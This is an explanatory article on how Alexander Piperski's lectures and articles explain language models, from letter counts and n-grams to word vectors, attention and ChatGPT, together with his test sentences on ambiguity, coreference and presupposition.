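# Alexander Piperski's popular explanations of how ChatGPT and language models work

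## Who Alexander Piperski is and what a language model does

Alexander Piperski is a Russian corpus linguist and populariser of linguistics. Corpus linguists study a language by counting and comparing what people have written or said in a corpus, a large, searchable collection of real texts. In lectures and articles for general audiences, Piperski explains how a computer program can get from word counts to some representation of what the words mean, and which sentences are hard for it to process. More recently he has written about how people talk to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text and has been trained on vast amounts of it.

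### Career and popular work

Piperski started out in the history of German, but he also taught computational linguistics, the subject of his public talks on machines and language. According to *Dr. Alexander Piperski*, his profile at the Russian State University for the Humanities (RSUH) in Moscow, he graduated from Moscow State University in 2010 and went on to a joint master's programme of the universities of Bremen, Palermo and Porto on medieval German literature. In 2014 he defended a dissertation on how German strong verbs, which change their vowel like English "sing, sang", developed over time. By then he was already working at RSUH, where his courses came to include corpus linguistics, computational linguistics and computer translation. According to his Stockholm University profile, he taught in Moscow from 2012 to 2022, at RSUH and the Higher School of Economics (HSE). He and the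 linguist Anton Somin drew up a computational linguistics course for HSE undergraduates, *Рабочая программа дисциплины «Компьютерная лингвистика»* (2016).

Piperski was teaching Russian language and linguistics at Stockholm University when his article on ChatGPT appeared in 2024. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's staff page lists him as a research associate at its chair of computational corpus linguistics. He takes part in a joint project between that university and the University of Birmingham on reading concordances. A concordance lists every occurrence of a word in a corpus, each with a little of the text around it.

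Readers in Russia may know Piperski best for *Constructing Languages: From Esperanto to Dothraki*, a book about roughly thirty invented languages and the people who made them. In late 2017 it won the humanities category of Prosvetitel ("Enlightener"), a Russian award for popular science books, as HSE's *Books by HSE Lecturer and Graduates Get Awards* reported. A few weeks later, the Russian Academy of Sciences gave the book one of its awards for young researchers, according to HSE's *Alexander Piperski Gets Russian Academy of Sciences Medal* (2018).

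The other half of his popular work is with school pupils. According to the *Problem Committee* page of the International Linguistics Olympiad, he competed in 2004 and 2005, joined the committee that prepares the problems in 2006, and is now its technical coordinator. A typical olympiad problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and asks the solver to work out the rules. In 2022 he and Alexander Berdichevsky published *Three Bells Past Midday and Other Linguistic Puzzles*, a collection of such puzzles on languages ranging from Swedish to Dyirbal, which requires no specialist knowledge. He also wrote a paper with Iomdin and Somin on linguistic puzzles that take their data from corpora. Because real texts vary, these puzzles can show tendencies rather than the rules found in traditional puzzles, and pupils often need some basic statistical thinking to solve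 them.

He had also been on the organising committee of the Summer Linguistic School near Moscow for ten years when the newspaper *Троицкий вариант — Наука* interviewed him about the school in 2018. It took 75 pupils that year and had three applicants for every place. Piperski and a colleague taught a course there on the complexity of languages, in three fifty-minute classes. He told the interviewer that they wanted to give the pupils not just slides but experiments that showed how irregularities arise in a language.

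Three of his pieces on computers and language have a firm date. The article *Статистика языка* ("Statistics of Language") appeared in 2019 in *Kvant*, a mathematics and physics magazine for school pupils. The slides titled *Заменит ли компьютер лингвистов и переводчиков?* ("Will the Computer Replace Linguists and Translators?") are from a public lecture on 26 January 2020, and they preserve his examples and headings but not the talk itself. The article *Вежливость в коммуникации между человеком и искусственным интеллектом* (2024) is about politeness between people and artificial intelligence and includes a small experiment with ChatGPT. The *Kvant* article and the lecture predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, according to Greg Durrett's *Intro to ChatGPT and Natural Language Processing*.

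### Predicting the next token

In his general introduction, *Языковые модели на основе нейронных сетей* ("Language Models Based on Neural Networks"), Vladimir Mayorov (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. It assigns a probability to any string of words, with high probabilities for strings that people are likely to produce. In Mayorov's example, *из окна сильно дуло* ("there was a strong draught from the window") should get a far higher probability than the same four words in a scrambled order.

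The definition has a second form, and that is the one that matters for ChatGPT. The probability of a whole sequence breaks up into a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. A program that can supply these probabilities can also calculate the probability of a whole sentence, and it can write sentences one word at a time.

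For a long time, guessing the next word had modest uses. Mikhail Tikhomirov (2025), in *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* ("Large Language Models"), mentions phone keyboards, search suggestions and speech recognition. Two of the examples on his slides show how much guessing well requires. One is a sentence with a gap for the name of the first human in space. The other is a choice between "I ate a fried nail" and "I ate a fried steak". Grammar doesn't help with either. A program that reliably fills the gap with Gagarin and prefers the steak must have picked up something about history and food, at least in the form of which words go together.

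In practice the unit is a token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Pieces are useful because no list could hold every word form, especially in Russian, where one noun can have about ten different endings. With a fixed set of tens of thousands of tokens, a program can write any word, including one that nobody has written before.

The text then grows in a loop. The model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small procedure picks one token, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the longer text goes back into the model. The example below applies this loop to a Russian sentence whose opening, *Осенью часто идет…* ("In autumn there is often…"), comes from Mayorov's slides. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity every word counts as one token.

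| Text so far | Likeliest next tokens, with invented probabilities | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| Осенью часто идет | дождь (rain) 0.70, снег (snow) 0.12, град (hail) 0.03 | дождь |
| Осенью часто идет дождь | full stop 0.45, comma 0.25, и (and) 0.15 | и |
| Осенью часто идет дождь и | дует (blows) 0.35, снег (snow) 0.20, град (hail) 0.05 | дует |
| Осенью часто идет дождь и дует | ветер (wind) 0.90, холодный (cold) 0.04 | ветер |

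The result is "In autumn it often rains and the wind blows". In each row, the remaining probability is spread thinly over all the other tokens. The probability of this exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of the four picks, 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.35 × 0.90, or about 0.033.

In the second row the procedure did not pick the most likely token. Tikhomirov explains in his slides that the ideal would be to find the text with the highest overall probability, but nobody can check every possible chain of tokens, so programs pick one token at a time. Greedy picking always takes the most likely token, and here it would have ended the sentence after "rain". Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities; with k = 2, "and" could not have come up. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up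 to at least p. Another setting, temperature, makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different days. In the newspaper explainer *Как устроена нейросеть* (2026) ("How a Neural Network Works"), Ilya Belykh attributes the difference to a random number generator, not a change of mood.

### Where the probabilities come from

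Older language models got next-word probabilities by counting which words follow which in a corpus. In a large language model, a neural network computes them. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between these units, which engineers call weights or parameters, determine the output for a given input. Belykh says that the leading models have hundreds of billions of weights and that the file containing them is the model.

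All of these models use the transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its central mechanism is attention. Tikhomirov explains that earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers and lost information when the sentence was long. With attention, the network keeps a separate list for every word and uses the ones that matter at each step. When it predicts "wind" in the autumn sentence, it can rely heavily on "blows" and hardly at all on "often".

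The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Suppose that the training text contains the words *Осенью часто идет дождь*. The training program feeds in the first three words and looks at the probability that the network gives to the fourth, "rain". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained network gives "rain" a probability of about 1 in 50,000. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 10.8 here and would be about 0.36 at a probability of 0.70. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this for each token in the whole collection. Elsewhere, "snow" follows the same three words, and training shifts the weights toward that word too. Over many passages, the probabilities settle near the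 proportions in which people continue such sentences.

The correct answer is already in the text, so no human has to mark anything as right or wrong, and this allows training on such a scale. By Tikhomirov's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters. Piperski gave his lecture between the two. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was later trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about sixty days on 2,048 processors. According to Belykh, creating a leading model costs over a hundred million dollars, while a short question to the finished model costs a fraction of a cent.

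### From text predictor to assistant

This first training produces the base model, which continues texts but does not usually answer questions. Tikhomirov illustrates the difference with a prompt (the text a user gives to the model) that asks how many wives are just right, three or one. The base model produces an excellent continuation, a rhyme in the manner of a song from a Soviet film comedy: if I were a sultan, I would be a bachelor. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, answers "One".

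The further training has two parts. In the first, people write good answers to a range of requests, and the network trains on these just as it did on ordinary text. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A separate network learns to predict their preferences, and the training program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A "good answer" is therefore one that a particular group of people, following particular guidelines, tended to prefer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired forty people and gave them sixteen pages of guidelines, but they still agreed with one another only about 72 percent of the time.

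According to the figures on Tikhomirov's slides, the two parts of tuning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's first training. The tuned models also had no advantage on a set of standard language-processing tasks, according to the slides. This suggests that most of what an assistant can do is already in the base model, and that tuning mainly changes which sort of continuation the model produces when the text so far is a question.

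For ChatGPT, OpenAI reformatted the instructions as conversations and had people write more dialogues, with one person playing the user and another the assistant. A chat is still a single growing text. Hidden markers show where each turn begins, and the model continues the text from the start of the assistant's turn. No step in the loop compares a sentence with the facts, only with what people usually write. Belykh therefore describes hallucinations, the plausible inventions chatbots produce, as a normal property of a word predictor.

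The same loop is now used for much more than chat. Belykh describes agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task, check the result and correct it. Belykh also describes orchestrators, which are programs that divide a large job among several agents working in parallel and keep them working until the result meets a set standard, without a person at every step.

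## From word counts to word vectors

Piperski opened his 2020 lecture with a slide showing a Russian paragraph about pandemics and an instruction to translate it into English. The next slide shows Google Translate's version, which is clumsy in places ("sometimes they talk about a pandemic of obesity") but perfectly understandable. He then explained how programs do such things, starting with methods much simpler than the ones Google was using by then.

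### Choosing a meaning with a dictionary

The Russian word *лук* can mean "onion" or "bow" (the weapon). It means an onion in "Mum bought *лук* and cabbage" and a bow in "The soldier brought the *лук* and quiver". People hardly notice the ambiguity, but a program needs an explicit procedure to resolve it. Piperski's slides give one that uses only an ordinary dictionary. It relies on what he calls the law of semantic agreement, which is that the same components of meaning should recur in different words of a sentence. So the program looks up every word and chooses the set of senses whose definitions have the most words in common. This method is closely related to the Lesk algorithm, from 1986.

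For the sentence about Mum, the slides print the dictionary entries in full. The onion is a garden plant of the lily family with edible leaves or bulbs, and the bow is a hand weapon for shooting arrows. Cabbage has two senses as well, because *капуста* is also slang for money. Its main sense is a garden plant of the cabbage family whose leaves people eat. The entry for "buy" begins with "acquire for money". Leaving out function words and treating different endings of a word as the same word, the overlaps come out like this:

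| Sense of *лук* | Sense of *капуста* | Words in common | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| onion | cabbage | garden, plant, family, leaves | 4 |
| onion | money | money (with "buy") | 1 |
| bow | cabbage | none | 0 |
| bow | money | money (with "buy") | 1 |

The onion and the cabbage score highest by a wide margin. But the entries for "mum" and "bow" both happen to contain the word "usually", and a program that counted it would give both bow readings an irrelevant extra point. That error doesn't change the result here, but it might in "Mum bought *лук* and a knife", since a dictionary has no particular reason to mention knives in its entry for "onion". The method depends on what the dictionary's compilers happened to write, and they wrote for people who already know that a mother buying vegetables is unlikely to buy a weapon too.

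### The chess parallel

Trying every combination of senses also takes much more computation as sentences get longer. If each word has three senses, a ten-word sentence has 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations, and a twenty-word sentence has about 3.5 billion. Chess programs have the same kind of problem, and the slides cover chess just before the dictionary method.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon distinguished two strategies for a chess program. Type A examines every continuation, and type B examines only the promising ones. Piperski estimates how long type A takes to look three moves ahead for each side, or six half-moves. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30⁶, or roughly 10⁹, variations. A program that evaluates each in a microsecond needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to choose a single move.

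Type B is faster, but somebody has to define "promising". For decades programmers did this by hand, with rules about the value of pieces and positions. AlphaZero, a neural-network program from 2017, learned what was promising by playing against itself. According to the slides, four hours of this made it better than Stockfish, the most successful traditional program. In their hundred-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64 to 36 with draws counted as half a point. It played white in 25 of its wins.

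Unlike a chess program, which can generate its own practice games and use the rules to determine who won, a translation program has to learn from texts that people have written. Still, machine translation developed the same way as computer chess, from rules that experts wrote to regularities that programs learned.

### Three generations of machine translation

Piperski divides machine translation into a rule-based, a statistical and a neural generation. He described the first two in slightly more detail in his *Kvant* article, a couple of months before the lecture. Work on automatic language processing took off in the 1950s, and the early translation programs followed hand-written rules for how to translate a phrase under particular conditions. The rules took enormous labour to write and still worked badly.

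Statistical methods became prominent in the late 1980s, once there were corpora to count in. Piperski describes a program that looks at how people have solved similar problems and assembles a solution from ready-made parts. For translation, the parts are mostly phrases, so in the slides, phrase-based translation is the main form. Such a program learns from existing translations how often people translated one phrase as another. It then uses a language model to choose the combination that reads most like normal text in the target language.

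The slides give the most exact dates for the neural generation. Google moved to neural translation in November 2016 and added Russian in March 2017. The Russian company Yandex followed in September 2017 with a hybrid system, and Piperski gives 2017 as the year neural translation became the industry standard. His audience in January 2020 had been using neural translation for Russian for less than three years.

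### What counting can do

The *Kvant* article shows how much statistics can do without any grammar or meaning. Its first example is identifying a text's language from its letters. A program can multiply together the frequencies of the text's letters in each candidate language and pick the language with the highest product. When the candidates are Bulgarian, Russian and Ukrainian, this method gives Bulgarian 99.65 percent for a Bulgarian sentence about mathematics. But it also identifies the Russian book title *Математическая составляющая* ("The Mathematical Component") as Bulgarian, with 51.55 percent to Russian's 40.75. The method favours Bulgarian because it has fewer letters than Russian, so each is slightly more frequent on average.

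Counting pairs of letters solves this problem. Piperski credits the idea to the mathematician Andrey Markov, who went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by hand. Vowels made up 43.2 percent of all the letters, 12.8 percent of those that followed a vowel, and 66.3 percent of those that followed a consonant. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next item depends only on the current one. Using letter pairs, the program calculates a 99.94 percent probability that the book title is Russian. One reason is the ending *-ая*, common in Russian feminine adjectives, where Bulgarian and Ukrainian would have just *-а*. The counts therefore capture some grammar, even though the program has no rule about adjectives.

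The same method also works with words, and is then called an n-gram model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a bigram is a run of two. Piperski uses bigrams to correct the typo *руква*, which is not a Russian word. It occurs only 50 times in his corpus of 16 billion words, rare enough to suggest a typo. Four dictionary words are a single typing error away: *рука* (hand or arm), *рукав* (sleeve), *рукава* (sleeves) and *буква* (letter). The most common is *рука*, with 350,883 occurrences, and it is the right correction in "His *руква* hurts a little". But in "An incorrect *руква* is written here" the writer obviously meant *буква*, so the program has to look at the preceding word to choose correctly.

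The bigram probability is the count of the pair divided by the count of its first word:

P(буква | неправильная) = C(неправильная буква) / C(неправильная) = 53 / 50,267 ≈ 0.00105

*Неправильная* means "incorrect", and C is the number of occurrences in the corpus. "Incorrect hand" occurs 4 times, which gives a probability of about 0.00008. So the right word is about thirteen times as likely, even though "hand" is more than three times as common overall. If the program also looks at the word after the typo, it can multiply the two probabilities, which is enough to identify "sleeve" as the intended word in "My *руква* has torn".

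### Where counting fails

Neither form of "sleeve" follows *неправильная* in the corpus, so both get a probability of zero. This is harmless because the adjective is feminine singular and agrees with neither form. But acceptable word pairs can also get a zero. Piperski points out that he used *работающее исправление* ("working correction") in his previous paragraph, yet the pair doesn't occur in 16 billion words. Because the model multiplies probabilities, that single zero would make it rate his whole sentence as impossible.

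A bigger corpus helps less than one might think. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those that people have written down. A longer n-gram gives the model more context but is less likely to have occurred in the corpus.

The standard repair is smoothing, which sets aside some probability for unseen sequences. It is on the syllabus of Piperski's computational linguistics programme for RSUH, approved in December 2024. The simplest version, Laplace smoothing, adds one to every count. With a vocabulary of a million word forms, the estimate for "incorrect letter" falls to 54 / 1,050,267, or about 0.00005, roughly a twentieth of what it was before, because so much probability has gone to unseen pairs. The programme also lists interpolation,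 which mixes the estimates from longer and shorter n-grams, and backoff, which uses a shorter n-gram when the longer one is missing. Students then compare models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are on real text. A perplexity of 100 means that the predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

Smoothing does not help when related words are far apart. In another of Piperski's examples, the *руква* (a typo) of a shirt that Vasya bought at the airport "turned out to be too short". The verb is plural, so the writer must have meant "sleeves", but in the Russian sentence it comes eight words after the typo. A model would need nine-word n-grams to connect them, and no corpus has useful counts for those. Piperski adds that more complex algorithms can handle such cases.

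### Words as points in space

A more basic limitation is that an n-gram model treats each word as a separate symbol. It learns nothing about "working correction" from seeing "working repair" or "functioning correction", however often they occur. A program with some measure of which words are alike could apply what it has learned about one word to similar words.

Neural networks need something like this anyway because, as the slides point out, they work with numbers, not words. Piperski's solution goes back to the British linguist John Rupert Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." He illustrates it with five quotations containing *кашне*, a French loanword that a Russian speaker may well not know. One man has an old striped *кашне* wound round his neck on a stuffy night. Another hangs a damp towel round his neck like a *кашне*. Someone winds one round his throat, pulls on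 his cap and leaves an editorial office. In the fourth quotation, the *кашне* is worn with a leather coat and a cap, and in the fifth, a brightly checked one hangs over an open winter coat. None of the quotations defines the word, but together they leave little doubt that it means a scarf.

Distributional semantics turns this kind of guessing into arithmetic. Take three context words, "neck", "coat" and "soup", and count how often each occurs near the word in question. With invented counts, *кашне* might get (3, 4, 0) and the ordinary word for scarf, *шарф*, (8, 6, 0). Each word is now a point in a three-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

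cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 0 × 0 = 48. The lengths are √(9 + 16) = 5 and √(64 + 36) = 10, so the cosine is 48 / 50 = 0.96. With counts like these, a cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means the words share no contexts. If cabbage has (0, 1, 7), its cosine with *кашне* is only about 0.11. Dividing by the lengths keeps a common word from looking different from a rare one just because all its counts are higher.

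Real vectors are longer, and their numbers usually aren't counts. One of Piperski's slides shows the vector for the English word "cat", which consists of a hundred numbers between −0.22 and 0.24, beginning −0.035, 0.191, 0.027. A program can obtain such a list by starting with random numbers and adjusting them until they predict well which words occur near "cat". None of the numbers stands for a feature such as fur or whiskers. They are useful only in comparison with the vectors of other words. For example, the vector for "cat" should be much closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "Tuesday".

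Tikhomirov's slides state that words with similar meanings get similar vectors, then correct this in brackets to words that occur in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" both appear next to "water", "weather" and "soup", so their vectors can be close even though their meanings are opposite.

### From one vector per word to the transformer

With a single vector per word, *лук* is a problem again. The onion contexts and the bow contexts go into the same hundred numbers, which gives a point somewhere between vegetables and weapons. The dictionary method at least selected one of the two meanings. The program needs a vector for *лук* in this particular sentence. Mayorov draws the distinction with the verb *идет* from his autumn sentence. The verb has one vector as a word and a second, "contextual" vector once a network has processed the words before it.

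The network in Mayorov's diagram is recurrent, meaning it processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. Google's 2016 translation system, named on Piperski's slides, was also recurrent, with an attention mechanism added. ChatGPT's transformer drops the running summary and relies on attention to connect the words. The slides do not cover this change.

Attention works roughly as follows. The network turns each token's vector into three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each key a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

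In *Солдат принёс лук*, the first three Russian words of "The soldier brought the *лук* and quiver", the query of *лук* might score 2 against "soldier", 0 against "brought" and 1 against itself. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If each value has just two numbers, one for food and one for weapons, the values could be (0, 1) for "soldier", (0, 0) for "brought" and (1, 1) for *лук*. The weighted average is then (0.24, 0.91), which represents *лук* as mostly a weapon. In "Mum bought *лук*", a strong link to "bought" with a value of (1, 0) would shift the average toward food. These numbers are invented, and in a real model training sets the parameters that produce them. The network adds the weighted average to the token's existing vector and repeats the procedure in the next layer.

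Distance matters much less here than in an n-gram model, because the network can compare a token directly with one eight places back. But each token in GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, has access only to the tokens before it, as Southern Federal University's *LLM (Large Language Models)* explains. The cabbage therefore can't change the vector of an onion that precedes it, although later tokens can draw on both. GPT-1 had 12 such layers, each with 12 attention mechanisms, and used 768 numbers per token, compared with a hundred for "cat" in Piperski's example.

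The slides also leave out training on next-token prediction at scale. Near the end, Piperski asks what computational linguistics needs and answers "RESOURCES!" People have to prepare resources such as dictionaries and collections of translations, whereas next-token prediction can use any text, and the amounts soon became very large. According to Southern Federal University, all of English Wikipedia made up only 0.6 percent of GPT-3's training data. In a timeline of large language models, Gubanov (2026) dates the period of scaling to 2020, when GPT-3 proved able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

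The University of Washington's *language models*, a lesson for students, covers much the same steps as Piperski, from bigrams to word vectors, and then goes on to self-attention. The University of Toronto's *How Large Language Models Work* starts from the same two problems that make vectors and attention necessary: words are not numbers, and a prompt can be any length. Piperski's account therefore still works as the first half of an explanation of ChatGPT.

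Piperski's more recent work does not supply the second half. His 2024 article covers how people talk to ChatGPT but not how it works. The RSUH programme lists chatbots, spelling correction and machine translation among its final topics, but the language models it names are n-gram models. He had already written in *Kvant* that computational linguistics was turning into a branch of machine learning. He thought linguists would still have work to do, because finding out what a neural network does with a text requires a linguist's skills.

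## The examples he uses to ask whether a machine understands

Before discussing methods, Piperski showed his 2020 audience a series of short texts that people understand easily but that programs of the time often got wrong. The onion and the bow were among the first examples. Understanding most of the others takes more than a dictionary. One requires a knowledge of grammar, and another requires knowing how many eyes people usually have.

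### Sentences with two structures

Piperski's slides include the sentence *Эти типы стали есть в литейном цехе*, in which three consecutive words have two meanings each. *Типы* means "types" or, colloquially, "characters", *стали* means "of steel" or "began", and *есть* means "there are" or "to eat". Of the eight combinations, four are ungrammatical, because "of steel" only works with "there are" and "began" only with "to eat". Common sense rules out two more. The remaining readings are "There are these types of steel in the foundry" and "These characters started eating in the foundry", and the sentence alone doesn't show which is meant.

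The sentence *Я видел их семью своими глазами* can mean "I saw their family with my own eyes" or "I saw them with my seven eyes", because *семью* is a form of both "family" and "seven". Piperski listed it twice, first under homonymy and later under "Pragmatics. Knowledge of the world". Russian grammar allows both readings, so a program needs the information that people have two eyes to rule out the second.

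He also used a well-known English pair, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". In the first, "flies" is the verb and "like" makes a comparison. In the second, the fruit flies are insects and "like" is the verb. The next slide has a Russian translation of the second sentence, *Фруктовые мухи как бананы*, or "Fruit flies are like bananas". It correctly treats the flies as insects but turns the verb "like" into a comparison. He doesn't name the translator on the slide, but the mistake looks like a machine's. The Russian is still a complete sentence because the language leaves out "are" in the present tense.

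Newer models can also analyse the structure of such sentences, which is harder than translating them. The February 2025 version of *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) reports tests in which models had to tell apart the readings of ambiguous structures and draw tree diagrams of their analyses. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The paper offers a speculative explanation, that o1 works through a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, much as a linguist would. Since o1 dates from 2024, current models can do at least this well.

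### Who "he" is

Pronouns pose a different problem, which Piperski illustrates with a long example, a magazine story about a fire at a psychiatric care home in the village of Luka. The orderly Yulia Anufrieva appears under her full name, as "she", as "this person" and as "Yulya". A program that collects facts about her has to recognize that all of these refer to her. It also has to work out that "all of them", the people she led out of the building, means the 23 survivors, not the sixty patients.

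A shorter example begins "Petya put the book on the table". One version continues "He was very tired and decided to have some tea", and the other "It was made of mahogany". Russian uses *он* for both "he" and "it" here, because Petya and *стол* (table) are both masculine. The Russian word for "book" is feminine, so *он* can't refer to it. To choose between "he" and "it" in English, a translation program has to determine whether *он* refers to Petya or the table.

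However, a program with word vectors could get both versions right by association alone, because in most texts words for tiredness and tea appear near words for people, and "mahogany" appears near words for tables.

Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences that make this shortcut much harder to use. Piperski showed two. In one, the trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase "because it's too small", and the question is what is too small. Replacing "small" with "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy, even though both adjectives go about equally well with both objects. In the other pair, a man can't lift his son because he is so weak, or so heavy.

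The name comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a whole test of such pairs as an alternative to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. A language model can take the test without any special preparation. The program replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compares two probabilities:

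P(… because the suitcase is too small) and P(… because the trophy is too small)

It then picks the candidate with the higher one. Guessing gets 50 percent right, and the best program in a 2016 competition got 58 percent. By 2019, systems that combined large language models with extra training on such problems had passed 90 percent, as Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). The trophy and suitcase example was therefore a few months out of date as a test when Piperski showed it in January 2020, though it still explains the problem well.

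### What the text leaves out

The football report on the next slide also poses the coreference problem, and understanding it takes some arithmetic. In three sentences, the report uses five descriptions for Spartak Moscow, including "the red-and-whites" and "the hosts of the Otkritie Arena", and refers back to Zenit as "the Petersburgers". The journalist writes that after Zenit's draw with CSKA, Spartak had a chance to catch up with Zenit on points. A win is worth three points and a draw one, so Spartak must have been two points behind after seven rounds. The journalist didn't give the standings because fans know them, but Piperski put the league table on the following slide.

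A little later, under the heading "Generation of texts in natural language", he showed an Interfax news agency report on the morning's exchange rates. A program can produce such a report by putting new numbers into ready-made sentences. Nobody would say the program understands money, so fluent output is poor evidence of understanding.

In conversation, people leave out even more. *Вы не знаете, который час?* literally means "You don't know what time it is?", but it is a polite request for the time, and "Yes, I do" would be an unhelpful answer. In another of Piperski's examples, someone declines a friend's invitation to a club that evening by saying "I have an exam tomorrow morning".

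The philosopher Paul Grice described how people interpret such replies. The listener assumes that this one is relevant, even though it doesn't mention the club. People want to sleep before an exam, and clubs keep them up late, so the answer is probably no. That "no" is not part of what the sentence means, since the friend could add "but I'll come anyway" without contradiction.

A model might also arrive at the "no" because many refusals in its training text look like this one. In *The Pragmatic Competence of ChatGPT*, Vasilescu (2025) argues that ChatGPT has its own competence, "generative machine-bound pragmatic competence", which only appears to simulate human social behaviour. A single correct reply about the exam would not be enough to tell which kind of competence produced it.

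Near the end of the slides come presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "Have you stopped drinking cognac in the mornings?" is familiar to Russian readers from Astrid Lindgren's Karlsson books, and anyone who answers yes or no admits to the cognac. Piperski then gave eight sentences about Petya and Vasya, without answers. These are five of them, with the usual readings added:

| Sentence | Is Vasya looking for a new job? |
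|---|---|
| Petya forgot that Vasya is looking for a new job. | Yes |
| Petya suspected that Vasya is looking for a new job. | Unclear |
| Petya did not suspect that Vasya is looking for a new job. | Probably |
| Petya suspected, for no good reason, that Vasya is looking for a new job. | Probably not |
| If Petya had suspected that Vasya is looking for a new job, he would have behaved differently. | Probably |

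"Forgot" presupposes that Vasya is looking for a job, and so does "did not forget". "Suspected" leaves open whether he is looking, while "did not suspect" hints that he is. According to one of the slides, such implications vary in strength, so a list of verbs marked "true" or "not true" would not be enough.

Baryshnikov (2025), in *Семантика интенсиональных контекстов и генеративный ИИ* ("The Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI"), argues that sentences about belief and knowledge are especially difficult for current language models. To interpret them, a program has to consider what is in somebody's mind as well as what is true in the world. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often models misinterpret the Petya and Vasya example.

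### What a right answer proves

Famous test sentences tend to end up in the training text. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data in 2020, it found 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas it had used as a test. The model's score was only about 2.6 percent lower on the problems the check had not flagged, so memorization explained little of its score. The check was still necessary, and it is harder for outsiders to do when a company keeps its training data private.

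Surface cues are harder to spot. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 problems of the Winograd type and filtered out those that a program could solve from word associations. The best systems at the time scored between 59 and 79 percent, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94 percent. The researchers also built a system that scored 90 percent on the original schemas. Some of what seemed to be skill on the old test had come from the way people wrote the questions. Later models closed much of the gap with people, and OpenAI reported a WinoGrande score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023.

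A good way to block shortcuts is to change one thing at a time, as linguists do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, illustrate this with "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The experimenter compares the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" after "cabinet". Because "cabinet" is singular, a model that relies on the nearest noun will wrongly prefer "is". The experimenter can also add words between "keys" and the verb until "keys" is too far back for an n-gram model to use. GPT-2 prefers the correct verb in all but a few such cases.

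A sentence's probability alone does not show whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common.

Even with good controls, a model can be right for the wrong reasons. ChatGPT once answered Piperski's question about the noun *рыбина* ("a fish") correctly but gave an explanation that contradicted its answer. One right answer to a famous sentence is therefore very weak evidence that a model has picked up the relevant distinction, but right answers to hundreds of new pairs, with the obvious shortcuts blocked, are good evidence. Some philosophers would not call that understanding, however high the score.

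### The Chinese room

One of Piperski's slides includes the best-known argument for refusing to say that a machine understands. The slide has the name of the American philosopher John Searle, his year of birth and a short description, "a thought experiment about the limits of artificial intelligence (1980)".

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle challenged claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one of his stories, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although that isn't in the story. They infer it much as they do in the examples of the exam and the club. Some researchers thought that a program that also answered "no" understood the story.

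Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him sheets of Chinese symbols, and he has a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and specify which ones to pass back. The people outside call the sheets "stories" and "questions" and his replies "answers". If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he does everything a computer does when it runs such a program. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

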